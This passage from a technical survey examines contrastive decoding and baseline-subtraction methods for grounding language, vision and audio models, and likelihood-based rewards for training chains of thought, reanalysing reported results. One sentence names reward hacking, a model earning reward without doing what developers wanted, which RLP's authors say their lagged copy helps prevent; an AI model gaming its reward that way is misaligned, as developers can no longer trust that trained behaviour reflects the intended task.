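To test this, Yuan and colleagues split Natural Questions by whether the passage conflicted with what LLaMA2-13B had learned in training. On the questions with a conflict, ordinary decoding scored 38.5, context-aware decoding 40.5 and COIECD 39.9. On the rest, the scores were 73.1, 67.5 and 72.4. COIECD's gain was slightly smaller than context-aware decoding's, but so much less was lost on the other questions that it scored 0.9 points higher than ordinary decoding overall. When the passages came from a real search system, many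 were unhelpful. On questions the model couldn't answer without a passage, COIECD's lead over ordinary decoding shrank to 0.04 points, and context-aware decoding fell 0.6 points behind ordinary decoding.

CoCoA combines three signals. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, measure the divergence between the two runs with a formula that is more sensitive to unlikely tokens. They also measure how much the document reduces the model's uncertainty, and how far the top token leads the second once the model has read the document. The signals set a weight λ between 0 and 1 in

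λ log p(with the document) + (1 − λ) log p(without it)

This is a weighted average, so it never subtracts anything. It could not put "three" first in the World Cup table, because "two" ranks first both with and without the document. Even so, the paper reports that Llama3-70B scored 88.3 on NQ-Swap with this method, compared with 55.7 with greedy decoding and 70.1 with AdaCAD. Over six tests, it averaged 9.2 points more than with AdaCAD.

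The published program may explain the discrepancy. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* that the program by default fixes λ at 0.5 and adds the full log-ratio. The sum is 1.5 times the log-probability with the document minus 0.5 times the log-probability without it, which is context-aware decoding with α = 0.5. If the reported experiments used those settings, the conflict signals did not produce the gains.

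The clearest comparison of the methods uses two sets of altered passages. In NQ-Swap, the passage contradicts the model's memory. Wang and colleagues built the other set, NQ-Synth, in which the passage contains the answer Llama3-70B gave without seeing the passage. Each score is the percentage of answers that match the passage. The CoCoA row comes from Khandelwal and colleagues.

| Method | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (agreement) |
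|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |
| CoCoA | 80.8 | 86.6 |

### Later tests on ordinary questions

Jiang and colleagues reran all four methods on four models with up to 13 billion parameters, and most of the results were worse than greedy decoding's. With Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, greedy decoding scored 31.6, AdaCAD 28.3, COIECD 22.3, CoCoA 22.2 and context-aware decoding 14.8. AdaCAD came closest to greedy decoding overall and slightly beat it with Llama2-13B.

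More surprisingly, the subtraction also did badly on questions where the model's memory was wrong and the document was right, the case it was meant for. Context-aware decoding lowered Llama3-8B's score on these questions from 59.5 to 21.8. The outputs show that the model lost points by continuing past the right answer. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it correctly answered Sudan, but at α = 1 it went on to copy a whole sentence from the document, which exact match counts as an error. The document had slightly raised the probability of continuing rather than stopping, and the subtraction amplified that increase along with the increase for "Sudan".

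Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral-7B sometimes produced strings of underscores or a copyright notice from a website. These failures are more serious than Llama3-8B's long answer about Sudan, which was correct and only broke the required format.

Differences in scoring and prompts may also explain why the same method's results vary so much across papers. Wang and colleagues found that context-aware decoding raised Llama3-8B's score on NQ-Swap by 30 points, which would be hard to achieve if most answers ran on too long to match the reference answer. The experiments show that the subtraction makes a model more likely to choose the document's answer over a conflicting one from memory, but not that the complete text will be better, because the subtraction affects every token, including punctuation and the token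 that ends the text.

Newer methods are designed to keep the benefit without this side effect. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Accept or Repair* (2026) both aim to preserve answers that were already good. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) adds a bonus to tokens that the source supports. This improved summaries and answers, but the version that sets a separate bonus for each token was not consistently better when the source strongly conflicted with the model's memory.

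### Finding unsupported sentences

The same comparison can check a text after a model has written it, which avoids these side effects because the check doesn't change the text. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* flags sentences in a finished answer that have a low average log-ratio. The scoring model can be small and need not be the one that wrote the answer.

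The main test used 600 answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported parts of model-written answers and summaries. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six scoring models, the log-ratio reached 0.717 to 0.745. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is with the source present, reached 0.597 to 0.666. A model can assign high probability to an invented sentence if it fits the topic, and perplexity doesn't show whether that probability came from the source.

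Scoring whole answers would hide some of the errors. With the largest scoring model (14 billion parameters), AUC was 0.745 when each sentence had its own score and 0.690 when each sentence was given the average score for its answer. The detector can also remove one passage at a time to find which passage a sentence depends on most. For 120 supported sentences, three annotators judged that this passage fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases.

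Checkers that assess support directly were more accurate. MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, reached 0.831 when it read the whole source, and a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to judge each sentence reached 0.853. Adding the sensitivity measures did not significantly improve either one. The log-ratio's main advantages are that its score needs no labelled examples and takes little computation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model, it used about one forty-seventh as much computation as the prompted judge.

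The detector was weakest on RAGBench, a set of short answers to factual questions, where the AUC was 0.603. A model can often produce such answers from memory, so the detector may flag a sentence that the source fully supports. It can also miss an invented sentence if the source's topic makes that sentence more probable without supporting it.

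## Does the same subtraction stop models describing things that are not in an image or recording?

Models that take images or sound can also answer from their prior instead of the evidence. A vision-language model may describe surfboards in a photograph that has none, because similar photographs in its training data had them. Researchers call this object hallucination. The prior here is what the model would predict from the words alone.

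Subtracting the prior appeared to bring clear gains in early tests, but later experiments traced most of the best-known method's gains to other causes. Some variants do favour the right answer.

### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model once with the original image and once with a copy blurred by random noise. They combine the two sets of logits with the same formula as context-aware decoding, at α = 1. They also apply the plausibility constraint, which drops any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. The method needs no extra training.

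The noise is meant to make the model fall back on its prior. In one example, as noise is added to a photograph of a black banana, the model gives "black" a lower probability and "yellow" and "green" higher ones. Subtracting the noisy run's scores should therefore favour "black".

The main test was POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present. The other half name an absent object, chosen in one of three ways: at random, from common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture ("adversarial"). Accuracy rose for all three models tested, by up to 5.8 percentage points.

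However, the precision and recall figures show that hallucinations sometimes became more common. On adversarial questions about COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the accuracy of the open model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 79.0% to 80.9%. It recognised 83.3% of the objects that were present, up from 72.8%, but it also answered "yes" for about 21.5% of the absent objects, up from 14.8%. Another model, InstructBLIP, improved as intended on the random questions, where its rate of false "yes" answers fell from about 17.8% to 10.3%.

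Several variants construct the baseline differently. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image intact and adds a misleading instruction to the prompt. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that the model's early layers attend to least. AvisC also alters the model's internal representation of the image, using the model's attention as a guide.

### The constraint without the subtraction

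Leng and colleagues drew answers at random from the model's probabilities, both with and without their method. This affects the comparison because the plausibility constraint makes sampling less random. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, give the example of a photograph with no mobile phone in it. Asked whether there is one, LLaVA-1.5 gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling gets the question wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes every token below 9.12%, including "Yes", so the model always answers correctly even without the noisy image.

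To measure the constraint's effect, Yin and colleagues sampled with the constraint but without the subtraction. They describe the gain as about 2.5%, but their results on GQA, another source of POPE questions, show gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points. Averaged over three models and the three types of question, the constraint alone gained 1.4 points. With the constraint included, visual contrastive decoding gained 2.0 points, SID 1.2 and ICD 0.9. The constraint therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain from visual contrastive decoding and could account for all of the gains from SID and ICD.

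Greedy decoding removes all randomness. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, it scored 3.4 to 3.5 points higher than sampling. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with beam search, which keeps several likely continuations and chooses the most probable. On random POPE questions, beam search scored 86.7%, sampling 82.9% and visual contrastive decoding 81.8%.

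### A shift towards "yes"

The constraint doesn't explain all of the improvement. With greedy decoding, visual contrastive decoding still raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on random COCO questions from 87.1% to 88.6%. Yin and colleagues found that the model had been answering "yes" only 39.2% of the time, although "yes" was right for half of the questions. The subtraction raised that share to 46.4%. On adversarial GQA questions, where the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, the subtraction raised the share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

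Noise makes objects harder to see. Given only the noisy COCO images, the model said "yes" 28.2% of the time, so subtracting its scores favoured "yes". The banana example is different because the question already assumes there is a banana and asks about its colour. A noisy image may make a model guess a typical colour for a banana, but it can also make the model miss the banana.

Yin and colleagues compared the method with crude ways of getting more "yes" answers. One was to answer "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. This scored 89.6% on the random COCO questions, a point higher than visual contrastive decoding, although it adds no information about the image.

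In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how visual contrastive decoding shifted the answer to each question. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" about an absent object in 257 of 9,000 POPE questions, and the method pushed 96.5% of those answers further towards "yes". It raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.32 for these wrong answers and 3.60 for correct "yes" answers, so it barely distinguished between them.

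They then replaced the subtraction with a constant added to the "yes" score on every question. Setting the constant to the method's own average shift raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding. Accuracy should have fallen if the method were responding to individual images. The best constant reached 86.9%, though the researchers chose it using the same questions. The shift's variation between questions, which was supposed to carry the information about hallucination, had made the answers worse.

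### Image captions

The constraint can explain results for captions, but a shift towards "yes" can't. Bendre and colleagues asked three models to describe 500 COCO images and measured the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object, using an automatic check that covers only COCO's 80 object categories.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
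| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models, and the constraint alone did better than either contrastive method on the two newer ones. For LLaVA-1.5, Bendre and colleagues also kept the constraint but replaced the contrastive adjustments with random numbers of similar size. The percentage of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding to 51.4% with its random replacement, and from 51.8% with SID to 51.5%.

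These comparisons all used sampling for the contrastive methods. Yin and colleagues instead used greedy decoding both with and without visual contrastive decoding, and found that the method raised the percentage of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 21.6% to 25.4%. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes it as a method that "ensures visual grounding".

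The captions may get worse because the subtraction also changes words that don't name objects. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, found that five contrastive methods made captions more descriptive. In a separate test, they gave a model either a plain opening or a more descriptive one that named no additional objects. The descriptive opening raised the percentage of continuations that mentioned an absent object from 20.0% to 31.7%.

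### Checking the direction of each correction

CONCOR is also the name of a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built to separate the subtraction from these side effects. It has 2,000 images, and the main test is to identify which of five objects is present in each. Some of the four wrong options are objects that often appear in similar scenes. The benchmark compares the scores before the constraint removes any options. A correction counts as positive if it raises the true object's score relative to the average score of the absent ones. Raising all five scores equally has no effect, so a general preference for saying "yes" can't help.

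The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B differ greatly between methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Positive corrections | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Accuracy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 71.1% | – | – | – | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 69.2% | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 63.3% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 83.2% |
| SID | 81.5% | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 87.2% |

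Visual contrastive decoding moved most answers in the wrong direction, so increasing the subtraction strength from 1 to 3 made its results worse. ICD and AvisC nearly always favoured the true object, and greater strength improved their results. SID corrected the most answers but also made 81 correct answers wrong, and its accuracy fell at the higher strength.

ICD's result didn't carry over to other models. With the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, only 5.6% of ICD's corrections were positive, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. Accuracy can also fall when most corrections are positive. When visual contrastive decoding was used with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, 60.8% of corrections were positive, but accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.1%. This may be because a few large corrections in the wrong direction changed answers, while many small ones in the right direction did not.

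AvisC and SID improved accuracy on all four models, including on questions with several right answers. These are the best results for subtraction on images, but they come from choosing an object from a list, which is easier to control than writing a caption. SID did worse than greedy decoding on captions.

On POPE, Chen and colleagues found that SID scored slightly higher than AvisC, 84.7% against 84.5%. But SID raised the rate of false "yes" answers from 8.1% to 8.9%, while AvisC lowered it to 7.0%. With AvisC, the model also recognised more of the objects that were present than it did without subtraction, so the gain did not come only from answering "no" more often.

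### Sound recordings

Audio models show a clearer gain over greedy decoding. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods with greedy decoding on three models. The most effective methods subtracted the scores the model gave without the recording or with a noisy version of it.

Subtracting the output of a baseline run without the recording raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on SAKURA, a test of recognising animals, emotions, languages and speakers' gender, from 69.6% to 82.7%. The same method raised DeSTA2.5-Audio's SAKURA average only from 75.0% to 76.1%, and lowered its score on MMAU, a test of more advanced audio understanding, from 62.1% to 59.2%. Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 gained 2.6 points on SAKURA and lost 1.1 on MMAU.

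Lin and colleagues explain the difference by the kinds of mistakes the models make. About two thirds of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors were false claims that there was no audio, or guesses and refusals. Without a recording, the model tends to begin its answer with "Hmm" or "Sorry", so the subtraction makes those openings less likely. On average, the two best methods corrected 41.2% of the false claims that there was no audio and 34.2% of the guesses and refusals, but only 19.1% of confident wrong answers given without reasons. Nearly all of Audio Flamingo 3's errors were confident wrong answers of this kind.

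The gain for Qwen2.5-Omni is real, but it may not mean that the model processed the recordings more accurately. The tests were multiple choice, so making a model answer instead of refusing would produce some correct answers by chance. A useful comparison would be a model instructed to always choose an option.

Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026), in *Does Location Matter?*, counted the answers that subtraction fixed separately from those it broke. They asked models whether a recording contained a particular sound, and scored only the cases in which the model had said "yes". Qwen2-Audio was correct in 2,488 of these cases and hallucinated the sound in 1,867. Subtracting the scores it gave without any audio fixed 40.7% of the hallucinations and broke 11.1% of the correct answers, which raised accuracy from 57.1% to 68.2%.

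Without audio, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.935 when the sound was present and 0.928 when it was absent, so the prior carried almost no information about which claims were wrong. Subtracting a prior of 0.93 at α = 1 is much like raising the threshold for accepting a "yes" from 50% to 78%. This can help with a model that answers "yes" too often, but raising the threshold directly might work just as well.

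The same subtraction changed none of Audio Flamingo 3's answers in the test. The test covered only claims to which the model had already said "yes", and it was right in 93.0% of those cases. Its prior leaned towards "no", so subtracting it favoured "yes", which these answers already were. The test would not have counted any new false claims on other questions. Another method silenced the part of the recording most likely to contain the sound, then subtracted the scores the model gave for that version. It corrected 4 hallucinations but made 45 correct claims wrong.

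### Controls for a claimed gain

Whether a method helps depends on the model's accuracy before the subtraction as well as on how many answers it fixes and breaks. If a is that accuracy, then

change in accuracy = (share of wrong answers fixed) × (1 − a) − (share of right answers broken) × a

For Qwen2-Audio, this gives 0.407 × 0.429 − 0.111 × 0.571, a gain of 11.1 points. The same rates would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 93.0% by about 7.5 points. Researchers should therefore report both rates, separately for present and absent objects in yes/no tests, and check whether adding a constant to the "yes" score gives the same gain.

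A comparison with greedy decoding shows whether the method improves on the model's most probable answer. If the method samples, it also needs a comparison with sampling under the constraint alone. If it decodes greedily, that extra comparison is unnecessary, because the constraint never removes the most probable token.

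## Can reasoning be rewarded only for what it adds to the answer?

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use rewards to train them to do this well. The usual reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer. This works for maths problems and computer programs, but less well for questions whose answers people can word in many ways. Developers can instead measure how probable a known correct answer becomes after the model writes its reasoning.

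A high probability for the correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning helped, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Several methods therefore treat the chain of thought as the evidence and subtract a baseline, which is the probability of the correct answer when it directly follows the question, with no reasoning in between. In the best-known versions, however, a later training step cancels some or all of the subtraction.

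### The group-relative advantage

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response gets a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. A reward of 0.6 means little by itself, since it may be good for a hard question and poor for an easy one. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced, deals with this by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the group-relative advantage of a response as

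advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Some versions leave out the division.

### RLPR

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the answer checker with the model's own probabilities. The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. The method then swaps in the reference answer and averages the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. This average is r. A second run, without the reasoning, gives the baseline r′. The reward is

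reward = r − r′, clipped to between 0 and 1

The upper limit never matters, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The clipping sets the reward to zero whenever the reasoning made the answer less probable.

Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to single words. Suppose the tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If a slightly different chain of thought raises the first to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the average rises only from 0.537 to 0.550.

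They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 prompts, none of them from mathematics. Its average over seven reasoning tests was 53.6, compared with 40.9 before training and 52.6 for the same model trained with a rule-based answer checker. They also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems in science problems, and Minerva, a maths test:

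| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Reward is r, with no baseline | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Keeps prompts whose rewards vary little | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Likelihood of the whole answer instead of the average | 33.5 | 34.2 |

Removing the baseline cost 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva, which Yu and colleagues took as evidence that the subtraction works.

### RLP

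Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, brought the idea into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. They chose one random position in each document and had the model write 16 different thoughts about what comes next. The reward for each thought is

log p(actual next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(actual next token | text so far)

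The reward is a log-ratio, and its second term comes from a copy of the model that writes no thought. After each training step, the copy's parameters move 0.1% of the way towards the current model's, so the copy lags slightly behind. Training treats the reward as a fixed number and only changes how likely the model is to write each thought.

With RLP, the average score of Qwen3-1.7B on maths and science tests rose from 30.32 to 36.03. Ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.85. (The maths part of these averages divides the sum of five scores by six. Dividing by five changes the three averages to 31.9, 38.1 and 32.9, which leaves RLP's lead almost the same.)

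Most of that lead came from science, where RLP scored 39.7 and the extra pretraining scored 32.0, which was below the original model's 34.5. On maths, the corrected scores were much closer, at 38.1 and 36.9. Writing thoughts also takes far more computation than reading text. In a separate test with roughly equal computation, RLP averaged 43.4 and ordinary pretraining 38.0, so extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain.

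### Why the baseline cancels

The following derivation uses only the papers' own equations. Let R be a response's reward before the subtraction, and b a baseline that is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtracting b from every reward also lowers the group's mean by b, so

(R − b) − (mean of R − b) = R − mean of R

The baseline cancels out, and subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change their standard deviation. Each response therefore gets the same advantage as it would without the subtraction.

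Suppose three responses earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the baseline is 0.5. The table gives the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Advantage | Reward − 0.5 | Advantage | Clipped at zero | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.2 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.17 |

Subtraction alone leaves the advantages unchanged. Clipping then raises the worst response's reward from −0.2 to 0, which raises the group's mean and makes the middle response's advantage negative.

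GRPO in effect replaces the no-reasoning baseline with the group's mean reward, so a response has to beat the model's other attempts at reasoning rather than its answer without reasoning. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the probability of an answer given directly from its average probability over all the chains of thought the model might write. If the answer in the example is a single token, the direct probability is 0.5, and the group's mean of 0.6 estimates the average over chains of thought. The two would be equal if the model's probabilities were fully coherent, but the two often differ.

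A shared baseline is useful in algorithms that don't compare responses within a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response makes training updates less noisy without changing their average direction. If an algorithm already subtracts the group's mean for this purpose, a second shared baseline adds nothing.

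### What explains RLPR's result

Yu and colleagues used GRPO by default, so removing the baseline subtraction can't by itself explain why scores fell. But the version without a baseline also had no clipping, and clipping does affect the advantages.

First, clipping gives zero reward to every response that does worse than direct answering, whether the reasoning lowered the answer's probability slightly or a lot. If every response to a prompt does worse, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Without clipping, training would still encourage the response that lowered the probability least.

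Second, clipping can change which prompts the model trains on. RLPR drops prompts whose rewards vary little, and clipping reduces that variation. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.24 to 0.17, which could be enough to exclude the prompt. Clipping most affects prompts on which reasoning often lowers the answer's probability.

The baseline may therefore help RLPR through clipping, even though subtracting it has no effect on its own. Part of the difference may also be chance, because the TheoremQA score covers 747 questions with two attempts at each and can easily vary by a point or two. Training a model with the subtraction but no clipping would test this directly. Under GRPO, it should perform like the model without a baseline, apart from random variation.

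Yu and colleagues point out that another part of their method, dividing the reward by the answer's length, is redundant under GRPO. All the responses to a prompt use the same reference answer, so its length scales their rewards equally, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. Similarly, subtracting the mean removes r′, except where the clipping changes the reward.

### What the baseline does in RLP

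RLP doesn't clip its rewards, and all the thoughts at one position share the same baseline. According to its equations, subtracting the group's mean reward therefore cancels the baseline, so it has no effect on what the model learns. RLP multiplies the difference from the mean by a constant instead of dividing it by the standard deviation, but this doesn't change the cancellation.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues nevertheless argue that the slowly updated copy is important. In their view, a frozen copy would fall too far behind the model, a copy with no lag would make the rewards collapse towards zero, and the lag helps prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developers wanted. Using a frozen copy or one with no lag would change the size of the reported rewards, but not the advantages.

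Their appendix includes a test of this. They trained the model with four update speeds for the copy, and its average score ranged from 38.82 to 39.54. They describe the results as a curve with a clear peak at the speed they chose. But if the program follows the published equations, the speed can't affect training, and the spread of 0.7 points shows how much results vary by chance. By comparison, increasing the maximum length of a thought from 64 to 2,048 tokens raised the average from 11.50 to 42.17.

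The baseline is still useful as a measurement. The log-ratio shows whether a thought helped, and its average shows how much thinking improved the model's predictions. This can differ from what training rewards. In another example from the appendix, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, so all of them made the prediction worse than no thought would have. The last still gets an advantage of +0.33 because it did the least harm.

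Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that this is sound, because moving probability from worse thoughts to better ones raises the expected reward. In the example, one update raises it from −0.550 to −0.528. They are right that the expected reward improves, but RLP can still encourage reasoning that adds nothing. RLPR's clipping would set all four rewards to zero, so the model would learn nothing from them.

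RLP's gains must therefore come from the rest of the method, which trains the model to write thoughts that make the real next token probable. One likely advantage is that the reward is graded. With roughly equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9, while an earlier method that rewards only correct predictions of the text averaged 35.7.

### Baselines that survive the comparison

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, use a baseline that does affect training. Their model reads a summary of a novel so far and a brief synopsis of the next chapter, then reasons its way to a detailed plan for that chapter. A frozen copy of the model measures how improbable the real chapter is (its perplexity) with and without the plan. The reward depends on the percentage by which the plan lowers the perplexity:

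| Reduction in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

These reductions add up over a long text. For a chapter of 3,000 tokens, a 2% reduction corresponds to a total log-ratio of about 61.

Using the percentage directly as the reward would have made the baseline irrelevant under GRPO, because the baseline only shifts and rescales the percentages, and the group-relative advantage removes both changes. With thresholds, the baseline determines which plans count as improvements. This matters because before training, the plans of a 7-billion-parameter model made the real chapter slightly less predictable on average. After the model was trained on 22 books, human judges preferred the resulting chapters on almost every measure to those from models without this training. The comparison supports the method as a whole, but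 doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

A baseline also affects training if it depends on the response. Suppose a method scores the answer each response gives instead of a fixed reference answer. Two chains of thought lead to different answers, and each raises the probability of its own answer to 90%, from 70% without reasoning for the first and 5% for the second. The log-ratios are 0.25 and 2.89, so training encourages the second response and discourages the first, although both answers had the same probability after reasoning. Rewarding answers that were improbable without reasoning helps if the model's first guess was wrong and does harm if it was right.

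Another approach would be to include a response without reasoning in the group. If it earned 0.5 alongside the rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its advantage would be −0.075, and training would make answering directly slightly less likely. If it earned more than the group's average, training would make answering directly more likely. The model would then learn to reason when doing so improves the reward enough over answering directly.

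Changing which responses are compared can also help. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bonus for answers that agree with the model's answers to other presentations of the same logic problem, minus the agreement expected by chance. Because every answer was yes or no, and all the responses in a group shared the chance term and the other answers, the bonus could only widen or narrow the gap between right and wrong answers. Training in effect rewarded only correctness. The revised version compares all sixteen responses to the different presentations in one group, where the bonus can vary.

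### Answering from the reasoning alone

A stricter way to make reasoning matter is to remove the question before the model answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had a model read a question and write its reasoning, then predict the answer from the reasoning alone. The reward is the log-probability of the correct answer after this reasoning, minus its log-probability after reasoning written by a frozen, untrained copy. Their algorithm uses the same piece of the copy's reasoning for all the responses to a question, so the frozen baseline cancels here too when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. The method is different because the answering step can't see the question.

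The table compares Llama 3.1 8B trained this way with a version that still had access to the question when answering. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Question visible | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
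| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |

Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of MMLU. Training also changed the reasoning. Before training, the model listed the numbers in an addition problem and gave a wrong total. Afterwards, it added them one at a time and wrote down each intermediate sum.

This method ensures that the answer depends on the written text, but it doesn't measure what reasoning adds to the question. A chain of thought that only repeated the question would make the answer more probable than an empty one would. The model could also settle on an answer and then write it into the reasoning. Viteri and colleagues argue that a model usually can't solve a hard problem while reading it, but this is less convincing for easy questions. They say they aim for informative reasoning, and don't claim that it fully reflects how the model reached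 its answer. Checking that requires separate tests on the finished model.

### When chains of thought shrink

Because a shared baseline cancels out, the choice of score matters more than the subtraction. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026), a study from Meta, compares several scores on two models with 3 billion parameters. Two of its datasets contain maths problems with short, checkable answers, and the other two contain long proofs and general instructions, for which no automatic checker was available. Nearly all of the study's methods compare each reward with the average of the others for the same prompt, so subtracting an unclipped no-reasoning baseline would have made no difference to those methods.

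These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the proofs. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer, so lower is better.

| Reward | MATH, % correct | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Right or wrong | 42.7 | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability of the answer | 44.2 | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
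| Average token probability, as in RLPR | 44.0 | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 43.3 | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, no reasoning | 14.4 | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

All the rewards worked about equally well on MATH when the model gave its most probable answer. When answers were sampled instead, the model trained with the log-probability reward got 34.7% right, compared with 41.4% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The log-probability reward teaches a model to spread some probability over several plausible answers, which improves perplexity but makes a sampled answer more likely to be wrong.

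The plain probability reward failed on proofs because the probability of a long text is almost zero. At this model's initial average log-probability of −1.29 per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². Better reasoning might make the proof thousands of times more probable, but the reward would still be practically zero. The log-probability would rise noticeably, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the log-probability reward was the only type that worked well in every setting.

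But it worked on proofs by nearly eliminating the reasoning. Chains of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting tokens, and the perplexity matched that of fine-tuning without reasoning. The same happened with the general instructions. On maths problems, the chains shortened at first and then recovered.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely reason for the initial drop. Before training, the reference proof was more probable straight after the question than after a chain of thought, and longer chains tended to make it less probable, so training favoured shorter ones. A no-reasoning baseline would have revealed this problem, since the log-ratio was negative, but subtracting the baseline from the reward wouldn't have changed the training. If reasoning adds nothing, a reward for its contribution should also encourage the model to drop it.

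It is less clear whether reasoning had nothing to add or the models hadn't learned to use it. Penalizing short chains kept the chains long but made the results worse. When the researchers first trained a model to predict answers that follow a chain of thought, its chains levelled off at about 100 to 200 tokens, but it did no better than a model fine-tuned without reasoning. They note that in an earlier experiment, a model trained with a related reward did eventually beat such fine-tuning on long answers, after about ten times as much training.

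## Can training reward a model for using retrieved documents, images or hints?

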